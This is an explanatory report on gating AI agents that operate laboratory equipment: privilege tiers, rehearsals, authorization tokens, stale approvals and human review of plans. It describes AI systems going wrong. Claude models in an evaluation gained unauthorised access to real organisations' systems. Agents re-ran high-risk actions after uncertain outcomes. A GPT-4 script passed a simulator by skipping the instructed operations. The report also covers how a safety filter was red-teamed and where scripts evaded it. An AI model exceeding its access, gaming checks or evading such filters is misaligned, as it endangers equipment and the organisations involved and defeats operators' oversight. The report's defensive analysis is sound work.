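During a rehearsal, the gateway could block all writes while still allowing readings. This would suit a large facility well, provided that the agent's computer has no other connection to the equipment. The gateway's list of permitted values also needs checking for general-purpose entries, because an entry that forwards text to an instrument is a raw channel.

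### Asking a person to approve code

Some experiments change too often for anyone to write a typed command for every step. Cai, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments*, present InstrMCP, which lets an agent and a physicist share a notebook, a document that mixes runnable code with its results. It has three privilege tiers:

- **Safe:** the agent can only read, for example by querying instruments and inspecting the notebook.
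- **Unsafe:** the agent can also edit and run code in the notebook, but a person must approve each of these actions.
- **Dangerous:** the agent can do the same things, and the software approves every request automatically.

In the unsafe tier, the agent changes an instrument's settings by running code, so general code execution is the normal route to the hardware. InstrMCP shows a person a consent dialog but doesn't predict what the code will do to the equipment, so that person has to work it out. This is an honest way to handle an unverified step, but it requires someone who can read the code to be present when the request appears.

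The agent can also define new tools while InstrMCP is running, and these have direct access to the live instruments. They go through the same consent rules as the built-in tools and have names and typed arguments, but they can contain any code. A dry run therefore shouldn't rely on a tool's description alone to predict what it will do.

InstrMCP also scans code for dangerous patterns before it runs. Cai and colleagues describe the scanner as an additional layer and acknowledge that nobody has tested it against deliberate evasion. They rely on operating-system and container isolation for stronger protection. They still exclude high-risk operations, such as warming and cooling a cryostat (a very cold chamber), because those would need interlocks beyond a consent dialog.

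### Cutting the route itself

Cai and colleagues tested agents in 1,850 runs with every request approved automatically. This was acceptable because the instruments were virtual and ran in a sandbox separate from the agent's, so no physical equipment could be damaged.

The isolation required a virtual instrument for each of the 37 tasks. Most of these instruments replayed measurements from real experiments, and they left out effects such as drift. An agent could also have bypassed the instruments by reading the data files behind them. In some runs, a check inside the notebook software blocked this. The stronger version kept the hidden task files in a separate container, an isolated environment whose files the agent's container couldn't open. The barrier for a dry run should likewise be outside the process that runs the agent's code.

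Du and colleagues recommend that an agent's container include only the files, devices and connections its work requires. A rehearsal container would therefore include no devices. On a small bench, it may be simpler to unplug the pump's USB cable after noting the starting state. Neither method reveals the extra 2 mL, because simulated pumps ignore unfamiliar text just as recorders do. The developer has to make the simulated pump report an error when it receives a command it doesn't recognise.

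People can also be wrong about whether a route exists. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a misconfiguration left some tests connected to the internet, although the prompts told the Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. The models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations, which they at first took to be part of the exercise.

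An agent that has been told that nothing can move may try commands it would avoid on live equipment. Before each rehearsal, the software should try to contact every device from wherever the agent's code will run, and refuse to start if any device responds. This check should only open a connection, because even a query could have side effects.

Disabling the actuators in hardware protects against commands even from channels that nobody knows about. If a switch cuts power to the pump's motor and the heating element but leaves their electronics on, no command can pump liquid or heat the block. However, the pump may report a fault when its motor doesn't turn, and the program may then stop for a reason unrelated to its logic. Someone also has to clear the devices' targets before restoring power, so that the block doesn't start heating.

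For most benches, typed commands are best for anything an agent does regularly, and the rehearsal should run where it can't reach the devices. Occasionally, a step can only be done with a raw command. If the agent needs to flush the tubing this way, the program can pause after the flush while someone measures the volume in the vessel. The rehearsal of the remaining steps then starts from that volume, and the agent needs another approval to reopen the raw channel.

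## Tying permission to the program that was rehearsed

Suppose the revised bench program passes its rehearsal at 4 p.m. and someone approves it to run at 9 p.m. Before the run, the agent might decide that the reaction needs more reagent and change the pumping in step 3 back to 5 minutes. The heater's owner might lower the block's maximum from 80 °C to 60 °C because a new type of plate softens in the heat. A colleague might top up the vessel from 4 mL to 6 mL. Any one of these changes would have made the program fail its rehearsal, but the approval still looks valid.

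Computer scientists call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025), citing 1996 work by Matt Bishop and Michael Dilger, describes a system that checks a condition, then acts as if the condition still holds after it has changed. AI agents are prone to this because they make tool calls in sequence, and something can change between any two calls.

### How quickly an approval goes stale

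An approval can go stale without anyone attacking the system. Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, measured this in five simulated computer systems that adapt to changing conditions, including a sensor network and a job dispatcher. They took actions that were acceptable when proposed and rechecked them against the state recorded eight simulation steps later. Depending on the system, between 3.4% and 24.7% of the actions were no longer acceptable. None of the systems was a laboratory, and step length differs among them, so these rates don't predict how often an approval would go stale on a lab bench.

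Their remedy is easier to transfer. It estimates how long an approval will last by dividing the safety margin by the recent average rate of change. The vessel may start with at most 5.5 mL, so 4 mL leaves a margin of 1.5 mL. If a dripping tube adds 0.1 mL an hour, the approval should last:

(5.5 − 4) ÷ 0.1 = 15 hours

The 15 hours start when someone measures the vessel. If a technician measured it at noon, nine of those hours have passed by 9 p.m., even though the approval is only five hours old.

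In the simulations, this rule cut the share of expired approvals to between 0 and 1.8%, although Shraga and colleagues note that blocking more actions can also lower the rate. They also acknowledge that a sudden change can happen faster than the estimate allows for. The colleague can add 2 mL in a few seconds, so the bench also has to check the vessel again just before the run.

### What a permission should record

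An authorization token is a record of permission that a gate requires before it forwards a call to the equipment. For the evening run, the token could record six things.

| The token records | On the bench | Change it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Exact program content | The seven steps as rehearsed | The agent changes the pumping back to 5 minutes |
| Parameters | This pump, 1.5 mL a minute, 3 minutes | Someone starts the same program with a longer duration |
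| Version of the limits | The limits in force at four o'clock | The owner lowers the block's maximum to 60 °C |
| Starting state | At most 5.5 mL in the vessel, block at 25 °C, arm outside | A colleague tops up the vessel to 6 mL |
| Expiry | Midnight | The run slips to the next morning |
| Number of uses | One | The program runs again and adds another 4.5 mL |

Software usually identifies a program by its hash, a short string computed from the program's text. Changing even one character gives a different hash, so the gate can recompute the hash before the run and compare the two. The main file's hash stays the same when a file it loads, such as a driver, changes, so the token needs to cover those files too.

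Parameters are harder to compare because people can write the same quantity in several ways. *LAP* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol between agents and instruments that converts the units and sorts the parameters before hashing them, so a pump rate of 1.5 mL a minute would match one of 1,500 µL a minute. The hash also includes the instrument and the operation, so an agent can't use permission for one pump to run another. Nobody has yet implemented LAP.

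Converting values to a standard form can introduce mistakes, because a faulty rule could treat two different commands as the same. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) requires the gate to reject a call if its meaning is ambiguous. For a whole program, comparing the exact text is probably safer. The agent then needs a new rehearsal even after changing a comment, but a rehearsal of the bench takes almost no time.

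Xu and colleagues' permissions also carry a version number for the policy in force. If the bench's limits were numbered the same way, the new 60 °C maximum would have a higher version number than the one in the token, and the gate would require another rehearsal.

Terraform, a tool that sets up servers from a written description, does something similar for the starting state. As a reply in the HashiCorp forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"* explains, Terraform numbers each new record of the system's state. A saved plan includes the number of the record it was based on, and Terraform won't apply the plan if the latest number is different.

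Requiring the bench to match the rehearsed state exactly would be too strict, since the block might be at 25.1 °C instead of 25 °C. It's better to record the range in which the rehearsal's result holds, such as "at most 5.5 mL" in the vessel. A counter of state changes misses any that software doesn't record, such as a colleague pipetting by hand, so a person or a level sensor has to measure the vessel shortly before the run.

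Another approach is to stop the equipment from changing in the meantime. *ADF-EA* (2026), which describes a system for agents that operate devices, ties authorization to the state captured when it was granted, so a later change requires either a new check or protection by the device's provider. LAP provides this protection through reservations. While one agent holds an exclusive reservation, the instrument rejects commands from other agents that would change its state. The reservation lapses unless the agent renews it, so an agent that crashes can't lock an instrument forever. A reservation would keep other agents from changing the pump's state all afternoon, but it wouldn't prevent manual changes, such as the colleague's with the pipette.

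An expiry time limits the damage from changes that nobody thought to record. LAP also rejects a task if the instrument's calibration has lapsed, even if the token is still valid.

### One approval, two doses

Suppose the bench program pumps its 4.5 mL, but the network drops the message that reports success. The agent sees a timeout and asks to run the program again. The gate knows that the first token is spent, so it issues a new one for the same approved program:

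4 + 4.5 + 4.5 = 13 mL

The vessel overflows even though the agent used each token only once. Xu and colleagues call this "semantic replay", because the agent reuses the permission without reusing the token. They ran three families of language models through 10,152 trials in which the outcome of a high-risk action was uncertain. The agents often made equivalent calls again.

Their solution is to count uses against the person's confirmation instead of the token. If a person approves *b* runs, the gate keeps a permanent record of that number, and every token draws on it. For each confirmation, this should give:

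effects ≤ runs admitted ≤ permissions issued ≤ *b*

The gate can enforce everything except the first inequality. If it admits a run and receives no reply, it can't determine whether the pump ran. Xu and colleagues' system retries with the same identifying key. This is safe only if the receiving device recognises the key and ignores the repeat, and many laboratory pumps would instead pump again.

For such a pump, it's safer to treat the permission as used whenever the outcome is uncertain. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes a system that marks the permission as used before the action starts and doesn't restore it if a crash follows. On the bench, a person would then have to measure the vessel and approve another run. The starting-state rule also guards against a repeat run, since the vessel would hold 8.5 mL after the first run and the program may start with at most 5.5 mL.

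### The trapped-ion system at Duke

Researchers at Duke University and the University of Maryland built a gate of this kind into the Duke trapped-ion system. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*, a preprint from June 2026, reports that the agent, which writes its own control programs, is based on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent connects only to a program called the safety filter, which handles a script as follows:

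1. A syntax screen examines the script's structure and rejects it if it contains a construct from a forbidden list, such as a command that would start another program on the control computer.
2. The filter runs the script in dax.sim, the simulator that Riesebos and Brown built for ARTIQ, on a separate computer. The simulator produces a line-by-line trace of every hardware operation.
3. The filter checks each operation in the trace, such as a frequency, a voltage or a pulse, against limits that the operator has set for that particular device.
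4. If every operation is within its limits, the filter issues a token for that one tool call with those exact contents.
5. The filter forwards the call to the server that runs the experiment, and the token is spent.

The filter blocks the call if a value exceeds its limit. If the simulation can't produce a pass-or-fail result, for example because its computer is offline, the filter also blocks the call and refers it to a person. The decision doesn't involve a language model, so a persuasive explanation from the agent can't affect it.

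The design assumes that the agent may make mistakes or be misled by an error log, but isn't deliberately trying to cause damage. It protects the hardware but doesn't check whether the experiment makes sense, and it covers only one outcome of each measurement. Within these limits, the agent wrote five stages of calibration, from cooling the ions to measuring how long their quantum state lasts, and needed the operator's advice on only one.

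The automatic token covers the script's exact contents and a single use, but not the starting state. The limit on uses is also weakened because the filter stores the hash of each script that passes. If the agent later submits an identical script, the filter skips the simulation and issues a new token, so the agent can run an approved script any number of times. This suits a physics calibration that needs repeating all day, but with the same arrangement on the example bench, each run would add another 4.5 mL.

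### Instruments that the simulator cannot cover

The filter treats three pieces of equipment differently from the rest.

| Equipment | Purpose | In the simulated trace? | Can the agent use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform generator | Drives a coil that cancels magnetic noise | No | Only with a token from a person |
| Gas doser | Lets oxygen into the vacuum chamber | Yes | No, any script that operates it fails review |
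| Oven | Supplies atoms for the trap | No | No, the agent has no interface to it |

The waveform generator is an instrument outside ARTIQ, so dax.sim has no model of it, and a person who permits its use has no simulated trace to consult. The agent used the generator to cancel interference from the 60 Hz mains supply, alternating between measuring the ion and sending an improved waveform. A person can issue a token that permits a set number of uses, presumably because approving every attempt in such a loop would be tedious. Tokens remain valid across sessions, and the operator can revoke them at any time.

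The operator has marked the gas doser's high-voltage line and valve as denied. This is sensible when even a value within the hardware's range could do irreversible harm.

The oven runs from a bench power supply controlled over a serial cable. Leaving the oven out of the agent's tools is the simplest of the three protections, but it works only while the agent has no direct access to that cable. The Duke researchers disabled interactive shells and port forwarding on the agent's connection, which removes two obvious routes to it.

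### Attacking the filter with 1,932 scripts

To find their filter's limits, the researchers attacked it on the Maryland system, using real control hardware but no trapped ions. They prepared 1,932 scripts, some written by hand and others by a language model, and predicted the outcome of each. About 250 further tests targeted internal interfaces that scripts don't normally use, including those that handle tokens.

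The filter rejected every intended action that exceeded a configured limit, whether a script set the value directly or the value built up over the repeats of a loop. In the tests, attempts to use a token twice, for a different tool or in two simultaneous calls all failed. Modified scripts did not inherit the originals' approval, and attempts to forge or erase the audit log also failed.

The campaign also tested whether the filter lets ordinary work through. It rejected none of the 631 realistic calibration scripts in a control set, which was apparently part of the 1,932. If these scripts are typical of a laboratory's work, the true rate of false rejections is probably below about 0.5%.

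The Duke paper attributes the clean result to the filter always making the same decision about the same script. Consistency alone doesn't explain it, because a filter with a limit set too low would consistently reject good scripts. The result also depends on the operator choosing sensible limits and on the simulator handling the kind of code in the control set.

Some of the other scripts got through the filter. *Can large language models (LLMs) safely run quantum experiments?*, a summary by the Maryland laboratory QLab, reports that the filter correctly blocked every unsafe or disallowed request. But it counts the scripts that passed at the boundary of the filter's protection separately, so that claim alone makes the protection sound more complete than it is.

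The campaign is valuable because few builders of laboratory agents publish the weaknesses of their own safety systems. But the people who designed the filter also designed the attacks, and an outside team might think of others. The researchers also chose the mix of scripts, so the share that got through doesn't measure how often a working agent would write a script that gets past the filter. Measuring that requires a long record of unattended operation, which they plan to collect but don't yet have.

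### Divisions of responsibility and open gaps

The Duke paper sorts the ways past the filter into two groups. The table gives each one a rough equivalent on the bench.

| What can pass | The paper's label | On the bench |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a device that the operator never declared | Division of responsibility | A stirrer that has no limits on file |
| A setting left over from an earlier run | Division of responsibility | The 4 mL already in the vessel |
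| A value that breaks no limit because the limit is wrong or missing | Division of responsibility | No entry for the vessel's capacity |
| A script approved before someone tightened the limits | Division of responsibility | A 65 °C program after the maximum drops to 60 |
| A forbidden operation that the syntax screen doesn't recognise | Open gap | A raw command that the software fails to spot |
| A device effect that the simulator doesn't model | Open gap | A command that changes the pump's units |
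| A file that runs outside the review | Open gap | A script started by a program that never consults the gate |

The filter is meant to guarantee only that no script drives a declared device past the operator's limit. An undeclared stirrer is outside that guarantee, so the researchers consider the operator responsible for its safety. They count a problem as an open gap if it could break the guarantee even when the operator has done everything right. The distinction is reasonable, since no filter can apply a limit that nobody has written, but it doesn't make the equipment safer if the operator doesn't know about this responsibility.

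The paper gives two different accounts of how the filter treats undeclared devices. According to the design description, the filter blocks any call to a device without configured limits and refers it to a person. According to the results table, such devices are out of scope and calls to them pass. Both could be true if the block applies only to devices that the filter can recognise in a script, while the table refers to channels that never appear in the trace, but the paper doesn't explain this. A laboratory that adopts the filter should test this by submitting a harmless script that uses an undeclared device.

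The researchers argue that a leftover setting was either covered by an earlier review or set by an operator. This argument works if each value is safe by itself, but it fails for the vessel, where the 4 mL from an earlier run and the original program's 7.5 mL are each permissible but overflow together. In the simulator as Riesebos and Brown described it, a signal's value is unknown until the current program sets it. A stricter filter could refuse to approve an operation whose safety depends on such an unknown value.

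The division covering tightened limits is the weakest of the four. A stored approval never expires by itself, and the filter doesn't detect when the limits change, so the operator has to cancel the affected approvals by hand. If the operator forgets, a script can drive a declared device past its current limit, which the filter is supposed to prevent. By the paper's own definition, this looks more like an open gap than a division.

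The researchers considered simulating every stored script again after each change, but decided this would take too much computation during routine tuning. Storing the version number of the limits beside each hash would require fewer simulations. The filter would then simulate a script again only when the agent next submitted it, and only if someone had tightened a limit since it last passed. Loosening a limit would not require a new simulation, because a script that passed under stricter limits will also pass under looser ones.

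Of the open gaps, the one in the syntax screen is the hardest to close completely, because a general-purpose language can express a forbidden operation in endless ways. The scripts that evaded the screen looked different from ordinary calibration code, so the researchers propose switching to a list of permitted constructs. This would occasionally reject a good script for using an unlisted construct, but that is worth accepting for equipment that is expensive to repair.

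The simulator's device models are simplified and don't yet reproduce every advanced feature of the drivers. Where they differ from the hardware, the filter may check one set of operations while the equipment performs another. The token doesn't prevent this, because it guarantees only that the script is the one the simulator ran. The researchers plan to improve the models and for now claim only that the simulation is approximately correct.

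The last gap matters most for anyone copying the design. One path allows a file the agent has written to run before the filter has reviewed it. The researchers intend to remove this path later but have left it open because closing it would slow the agent down. The paper elsewhere describes the filter as the agent's only way to act on the apparatus, which isn't strictly true while this path exists. A token protects equipment only if every route to the equipment requires one, so a laboratory that puts the filter in front of a pump or a heater should close the path first and accept a slower agent.

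## What the person approving the procedure sees

A token can show that someone approved the exact program that will run, but not that they understood it. Their understanding depends heavily on what was on the screen when they clicked "approve".

Suppose the agent sums up the revised bench program as "I'll warm the block to 65 °C, add the reagent, incubate for 30 minutes and collect the plate once it has cooled". Nothing in that summary is false, but a reviewer could approve the program without learning that it now adds only 4.5 mL of reagent, or that the plate will spend 33 minutes at 65 °C. The dry run's record contains both figures because the software builds it by executing the program.

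A record is less useful for finding omissions, because a step that the agent forgot leaves no entry. *From Prompts to Protocols* (Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz, 2026) describes an agent built into the Experiment Orchestration System (EOS), which schedules tasks on laboratory instruments. When asked to write a procedure for weighing a vial, the agent assumed that the balance didn't need zeroing first. A record of that procedure would look like an ordinary weighing. To notice the missing step, the reviewer needs to see the original request beside the record and know what a good procedure would contain.

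### An approval sheet for the bench

For the bench, everything a reviewer needs fits on one page. The sheet below is for the version of the program that reads the thermometer every 10 seconds and has a time limit on heating and cooling. It starts with the actions in order:

| Virtual time | Action | Reads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 min | Close the lid | 0 |
| 0 min | Heat the block to 65 °C | 48 |
| 8 min | Pump 1.5 mL a minute for 3 minutes | 0 |
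| 11 min | Hold at 65 °C for 30 minutes | 180 |
| 41 min | Cool the block to 40 °C | 150 |
| 66 min | Open the lid | 0 |
| 66 min | Remove the plate with the arm | 0 |

The rest of the sheet covers what the list of actions leaves out:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Changed since the agent's first version | Reagent cut from 7.5 mL to 4.5 mL |
| Starting state | Lid unknown, block at 25 °C, vessel at 4 mL, arm outside |
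| Final state | Lid open, block at 40 °C, vessel at 8.5 mL, arm outside with the plate |
| Duration | 66 minutes, with the plate at 65 °C for 33 of them |
| Vessel, closest approach to limit | 8.5 of 10 mL |
| Pump, closest approach to limit | 1.5 of 2 mL a minute |
| Block, closest approach to limits | 65 °C against a maximum of 80 °C, and 25 °C against a minimum of 20 °C |
| Arm, closest approach to limit | Enters with the block at 40 °C, the highest temperature allowed |
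| Reads | 378, with a cap of 600 in the real run |
| Branches not tried | Heating takes over 16 minutes; cooling takes over 50 minutes |
| Steps not verified | No raw commands, but the arm's clearance relies on an assumed cooling rate of 1 °C a minute |

The entries for the smaller dose and the arm's lack of margin deserve the most attention, though neither is a failed check. A large green "all checks passed" at the top would make both easier to miss.

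If the program still flushed the tubing through the pump's raw "send" function, the sheet would have to list the flush as unverified and the vessel's final volume as "unknown". If the interface kept showing the last calculated volume, with only a small warning beside the flush, people would be more likely to trust a number that was no longer valid.

### Shortening a long record

The full record of the bench program has 384 entries: 378 reads and six commands. The sheet folds the reads into the lines they belong to, which loses nothing because they are all alike and harmless. Larger procedures are much harder to condense. In *Opentrons introduces dynamic simulation, visualization for AI-generated lab workflows*, the chief executive of Opentrons told Demaitre (2026) that some workflows contain 10,000 or more actions. Reviewing 10,000 actions at two seconds each would take more than five and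 a half hours.

A summary that combines commands can hide the one the approver most needs to see. Suppose a program puts 10 µL into each of 95 wells of a plate and, because of a typing error, 100 µL into the last. The summary "96 transfers, 1,050 µL in total" is accurate, but it makes the error easy to miss. If the software combines commands only when their amounts and check results match, the odd well gets its own line.

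A long record should probably open with the steps that come closest to a limit, rely on unverified effects, can't be undone or have changed since the last approved version. Ordinary code should pick these steps using rules written beforehand, because if a language model picks them, the reviewer again has to trust an agent's account of its own program.

Sorting by margin alone would miss the bench's smaller dose, because 4.5 mL is far from any limit. The first page should therefore always show each reagent's total and the time spent at each temperature. A comparison with an earlier version has to cover the equipment's state as well as the commands, since the same commands can overflow a vessel that starts fuller.

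### What current interfaces show

In March, Opentrons (2026) announced Protocol Visualization for its Flex robot and scheduled the release for April. It replays a protocol on a virtual deck, and the user can step through one action at a time or jump along a timeline. The display tracks the pipette, the tips and the liquid in each container, showing changes at the microlitre scale. A view called Slot Spotlight enlarges one position on the deck. Opentrons presents the feature as a way to inspect AI-generated plans before the robot runs them.

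A replay like this is useful for noticing that the arm fetches the wrong plate. It is less useful for finding one wrong volume among thousands, because the viewer has to be looking at the right moment. The announcement doesn't mention a list of margins or untried branches. The feature works offline, so it can be used while the robot is busy, but because it relies on the protocol file alone, it can't detect that somebody has topped up a vessel.

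EOS shows the agent's procedure as a graph, with a box for each task listing its devices and settings, and lines showing the dependencies between tasks. The graph and the text that the system executes come from the same stored data, so they stay consistent. The reviewer can edit either one. EOS also checks that the devices exist and the settings are in range, and sends any errors back to the agent to fix. Angelopoulos and colleagues don't say that the graph shows the equipment's expected state after each task, which would reveal an overfull vessel.

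The EOS agent has over 40 tools. It can use the read-only ones without interruption, but it needs explicit approval to use any that change something. One approval can still cover many experiments. In a demonstration on a virtual laboratory, the agent submitted a campaign of 30 colour-mixing experiments, in which an optimiser chose new settings as results came in. Whoever approves such a campaign can judge only the range the optimiser may choose from, because most of the settings haven't been chosen yet.

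The same agent also reduces the work of writing a procedure. For one crystallisation campaign, Angelopoulos and colleagues calculate that a scientist would need at least 3,800 clicks and keystrokes to enter it by hand, against 140 with the agent. Much of that work is drudgery, but a scientist who types in every setting also sees it. With the agent, the review may be the first time anyone looks at the settings.

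Of these systems, Google's VERID keeps the most detailed records, although they cover only completed runs. According to *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories*, it lines up video, instrument data and snapshots of the digital twin on one clock, and links each line of code to the hardware commands it caused. In supervised runs, an operator also has to approve the script before it runs, and that approval applies only to the script VERID has checked.

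In one of VERID's tests, an agent prepared a series of dye solutions, each meant to be half as strong as the one before. Three of the four dyes weakened by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.5 at each step. The agent suspected poor mixing. A human operator found from the side-view video that the pipette tips were at the very bottom of the wells, where dense dye had settled, and that some tips were pressed against the floor and partly blocked. After the agent raised the tips by 1.5 mm, the factor was between 1.92 and 1.99.

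The cause was a default tip height of 0 mm. An approval sheet could have listed that height before the run. Someone with years of pipetting experience might have questioned it, but most other people would not have noticed the problem.

### How well people review plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people can tell a good plan from a flawed one. It analysed results from 248 people on the crowdsourcing site Prolific, each of whom worked with an AI agent on six everyday tasks in a simulated environment. For each task, the agent wrote a plan and then carried it out one step at a time. Three of the six plans had flaws. The study divided participants into four groups, according to whether they could edit the plan and whether they could approve or correct each step.

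The participants said whether they trusted each plan to give the right result. The ranges below cover the four groups.

| Task | Agent's original plan | Participants who judged the plan correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 11–27% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 11–21% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 3–10% |
| Set alarms | Correct | 80–97% |
| Book flights | Correct | 82–90% |
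| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 75–85% |

People did well on the correct plans mainly because they trusted nearly everything. The two groups that couldn't edit averaged 51% and 50%. Someone who trusted every plan without reading it would have scored 50%.

The plans got slightly worse on average when people edited them. Editing helped with the currency task, where the agent had combined two transactions into one step, but it lowered the scores of the three plans that were already correct from 5 out of 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8. On the bench, a reviewer who wants a change should have the program revised and then review a new rehearsal, because a correction can introduce an error as easily as the agent can.

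The currency task also suggests that people may judge actions better than plans. In the groups that couldn't edit, the agent missed one of the two transactions every time. In those groups, 11% and 20% of participants distrusted the plan, but 48% and 44% distrusted the outcome after the execution stage. They may have benefited from a second look, and more than half still missed the problem. But a dry run could list the single transaction before any money moved, and a reviewer could compare it with the two in the request.

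These percentages may not carry over directly to a laboratory. The participants weren't specialists, and an error cost them at most a bonus of a few pence. The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, a weak model by current standards. A better model would make fewer mistakes, though the remaining ones might be harder to spot. The participants also reviewed plans in prose and never saw the record of a rehearsal. Angelopoulos and colleagues say a formal usability study with laboratory scientists is still to come. So the case for an approval sheet rests more on reasoning than on evidence that people make better decisions with one.

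### The cost of asking too often

One response to people overlooking problems is to ask them for confirmation more often. In QuEra's laser pilot, the agent's requests for confirmation left some experiments paused overnight. noze lists these pauses among the limits QuEra acknowledged, although QuEra's own article about the pilot, *Holding the Light* (2026), doesn't mention them.

The article shows why nobody could have approved every setting individually. The agent tried roughly 12,500 settings while tuning the laser, and at ten seconds each, approving them would have taken nearly 35 hours. Instead, people set the boundaries, and the system detected and reversed any setting that made the laser lose its frequency. QuEra says people reviewed "every step", which presumably means each stage of the project, not each adjustment.

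A pause for approval can do more harm than wasting a night. Suppose the bench run starts at 9 p.m. and at minute 41 the agent asks for permission to cool the block. If someone answers at 8 a.m., the plate has spent an extra 10 hours and 19 minutes at 65 °C. Each approval request therefore needs a safe default action in case nobody answers. On the bench, the program could switch off the heater after five minutes without an answer and wait with the lid closed, provided a chemist has agreed that the sample can stand it.

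QuEra's agent decided for itself when to ask a person, so the number of interruptions depended on the model's caution. A fixed rule, such as asking whenever a margin falls below a set amount, is easier to predict, and a rehearsal can apply it in advance. The reviewer in the afternoon would then know how many questions to expect overnight, at least on the paths the rehearsal covered.

An agent should ask some questions even earlier, before it writes the procedure. The EOS agent first designed the crystallisation campaign to maximise yield alone, whereas the laboratory's own software also optimised for purity and the removal of impurities. When Angelopoulos and colleagues gave the agent a tool for asking questions, it asked about the goals because the request hadn't specified them. The scientist was already at the keyboard, so answering took very little effort.

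### One approval or six

The bench program has six commands that make something happen. A person could approve the whole rehearsed procedure once, or each command as it comes up.

| | Approve the whole rehearsed procedure | Approve each action |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 1 | 6, or 384 if reads also need approval |
| When someone must be available | Before the run | Throughout the 66 minutes |
| The original program would overfill the vessel | The sheet shows 11.5 mL | The request shows only "1.5 mL a minute for 5 minutes", unless it includes the carried state |
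| A colleague tops up the vessel after the rehearsal | Missed, unless the software checks again | Caught, if the person looks at the vessel |
| The block cools too slowly | Missed, unless the software checks again | Caught, if the request includes the real temperature |

Approving each action works best when the right decision depends on something learned only during the run. In He and colleagues' study, for example, the plan for the trip to Japan was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. When participants could check each step, the share of correct results rose from 3–6% to 22–23%, though most were still wrong. Across all six tasks, checking each step made no significant difference to accuracy and increased the effort participants reported.

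Approving each action can also be less thorough than it sounds, because one action may contain many others. For example, the laser-alignment script that Claude wrote in Anthropic's tests runs with a single command. A person asked to approve that command would be approving everything in the script, without a record of what it does.

For a fixed program like the bench's, it seems best to approve the whole procedure once and have the control software repeat the checks that depend on real conditions. The software would call a person only if a value fell outside the rehearsed range or the program reached an unverified step. On most nights it would call nobody, so a call would get attention. If the software can't repeat those checks, or the agent is still making decisions during the run, there is a stronger case for approving individual actions, starting with the irreversible ones.

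### Who is able to judge

The entries on the approval sheet require different kinds of knowledge to check. A chemist can say whether 4.5 mL of reagent is enough and whether the sample will survive 33 minutes at 65 °C. The technician who looks after the heater knows whether it really cools by 1 °C a minute. Someone who can read the code can best say what happens if the heating time limit expires. In a small laboratory, one person may know all of this, but assuming so would be unwise.

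Much of the relevant knowledge has never been written down. Opentrons' chief executive told Demaitre that checking an experiment often relies on what experienced scientists notice at the bench, such as how a liquid behaves in a well. At QuEra, a laser specialist more than once stopped the agent from pursuing ideas that seemed right but were wrong. Genentech's researchers also had to intervene when their agent kept stirring bubbles into a sample.

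In He and colleagues' study, people who had used language models more were no better at judging the plans. Those with more experience of automatic assistants were slightly worse at judging whether the agent had carried out a task correctly, though the correlation was weak. These results give no reason to choose the laboratory's keenest AI user as its reviewer.

One solution is to divide the sheet so that the chemist approves the amounts and times and the technician approves the limits and assumed rates. This takes longer, but neither has to repeat their part until something in it changes. For example, the technician's approval of the heater could last for months, even if the chemist had to look again as soon as the agent changed the dose.

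## How well a clean rehearsal predicts the physical run

The revised bench program's approval sheet shows no failed checks, but that alone doesn't establish that the run will work. A pass can support four different claims, and each needs its own evidence.

### Four claims behind one pass

| Claim | What supports it | On the bench | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program is well formed | A compiler or a format check | Every step names a real operation and gives its arguments | A step could request 500 °C |
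| Its commands stay within limits | A dry run through the drivers' checks | 65 °C and 1.5 mL a minute are both permissible | Five minutes of pumping could overflow the vessel |
| The modelled equipment behaves as intended | A dry run with carried state, or a simulation with a digital twin | The vessel ends at 8.5 mL and the block at 40 °C | The real block could cool more slowly |
| The real run is safe and achieves its purpose | Physical trials and real runs | The reaction works and nothing breaks | The next run could start from different conditions |

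A format check has no access to the limits, and limit checks alone would have missed the original program's overflow. A model includes only the physics someone put into it, and the bench's model has no chemistry.

High scores can therefore be weaker evidence about the physical run than they seem. *AutoLabs* (Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that write procedures for a liquid handler and check their own output for mistakes such as adding two chemicals in one step. The researchers compared the agents' steps with procedures they had written by hand for five experiments, and the agents scored above 0.89 out of 1 on difficult syntheses. But the score only compares written procedures, so it would not change if a pump delivered too little liquid.

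A program can also pass for the wrong reason. In *When the World Is the Test Suite*, Li and colleagues describe an early test in which GPT-4 wrote scripts for a pipetting robot and revised them after errors in the vendor's simulator. One script eventually ran cleanly, but only because it avoided the errors without performing the instructed operations.

### Factory programs on a live controller

Programmable logic controllers (PLCs) are the computers that run factory equipment. In *SemaPLC*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared their own language-model system for writing PLC programs with three others. Each system attempted 65 tasks with each of seven language models, and every program had to fit into an existing factory project.

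The static score is the percentage of checks that a program's text passes, such as whether it contains a required call or number. The dynamic score measures how often the program's outputs matched those of a hidden reference program given the same inputs. Both programs ran on a live controller runtime, the software that executes PLC programs.

| System | Mean static score | Mean dynamic score |
|---|---|---|
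| LLM4PLC | 75.7 | 22.4 |
| AutoPLC | 74.0 | 31.4 |
| Agents4PLC | 71.7 | 30.3 |
| SemaPLC | 81.6 | 52.2 |

The static scores are within 10 points of one another, while the dynamic scores spread over almost 30. LLM4PLC has the best static score of the three older systems and the worst dynamic score. One reason is that a program can contain the right pieces of text and still fail to compile. Only 58.7% of LLM4PLC's programs compiled, and the rest scored zero on the dynamic test. Many of the programs would never have started, so the low dynamic scores don't mean that most would have driven a machine wrongly.

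Other programs run but do the wrong thing. One task called for a setpoint of 500 when flow was low and 2,500 when a sensor failed, with the sensor failure taking priority. The Agents4PLC program contained both numbers, but its order let 500 replace 2,500 when both conditions held. A check that only looked for the two numbers would have passed it.

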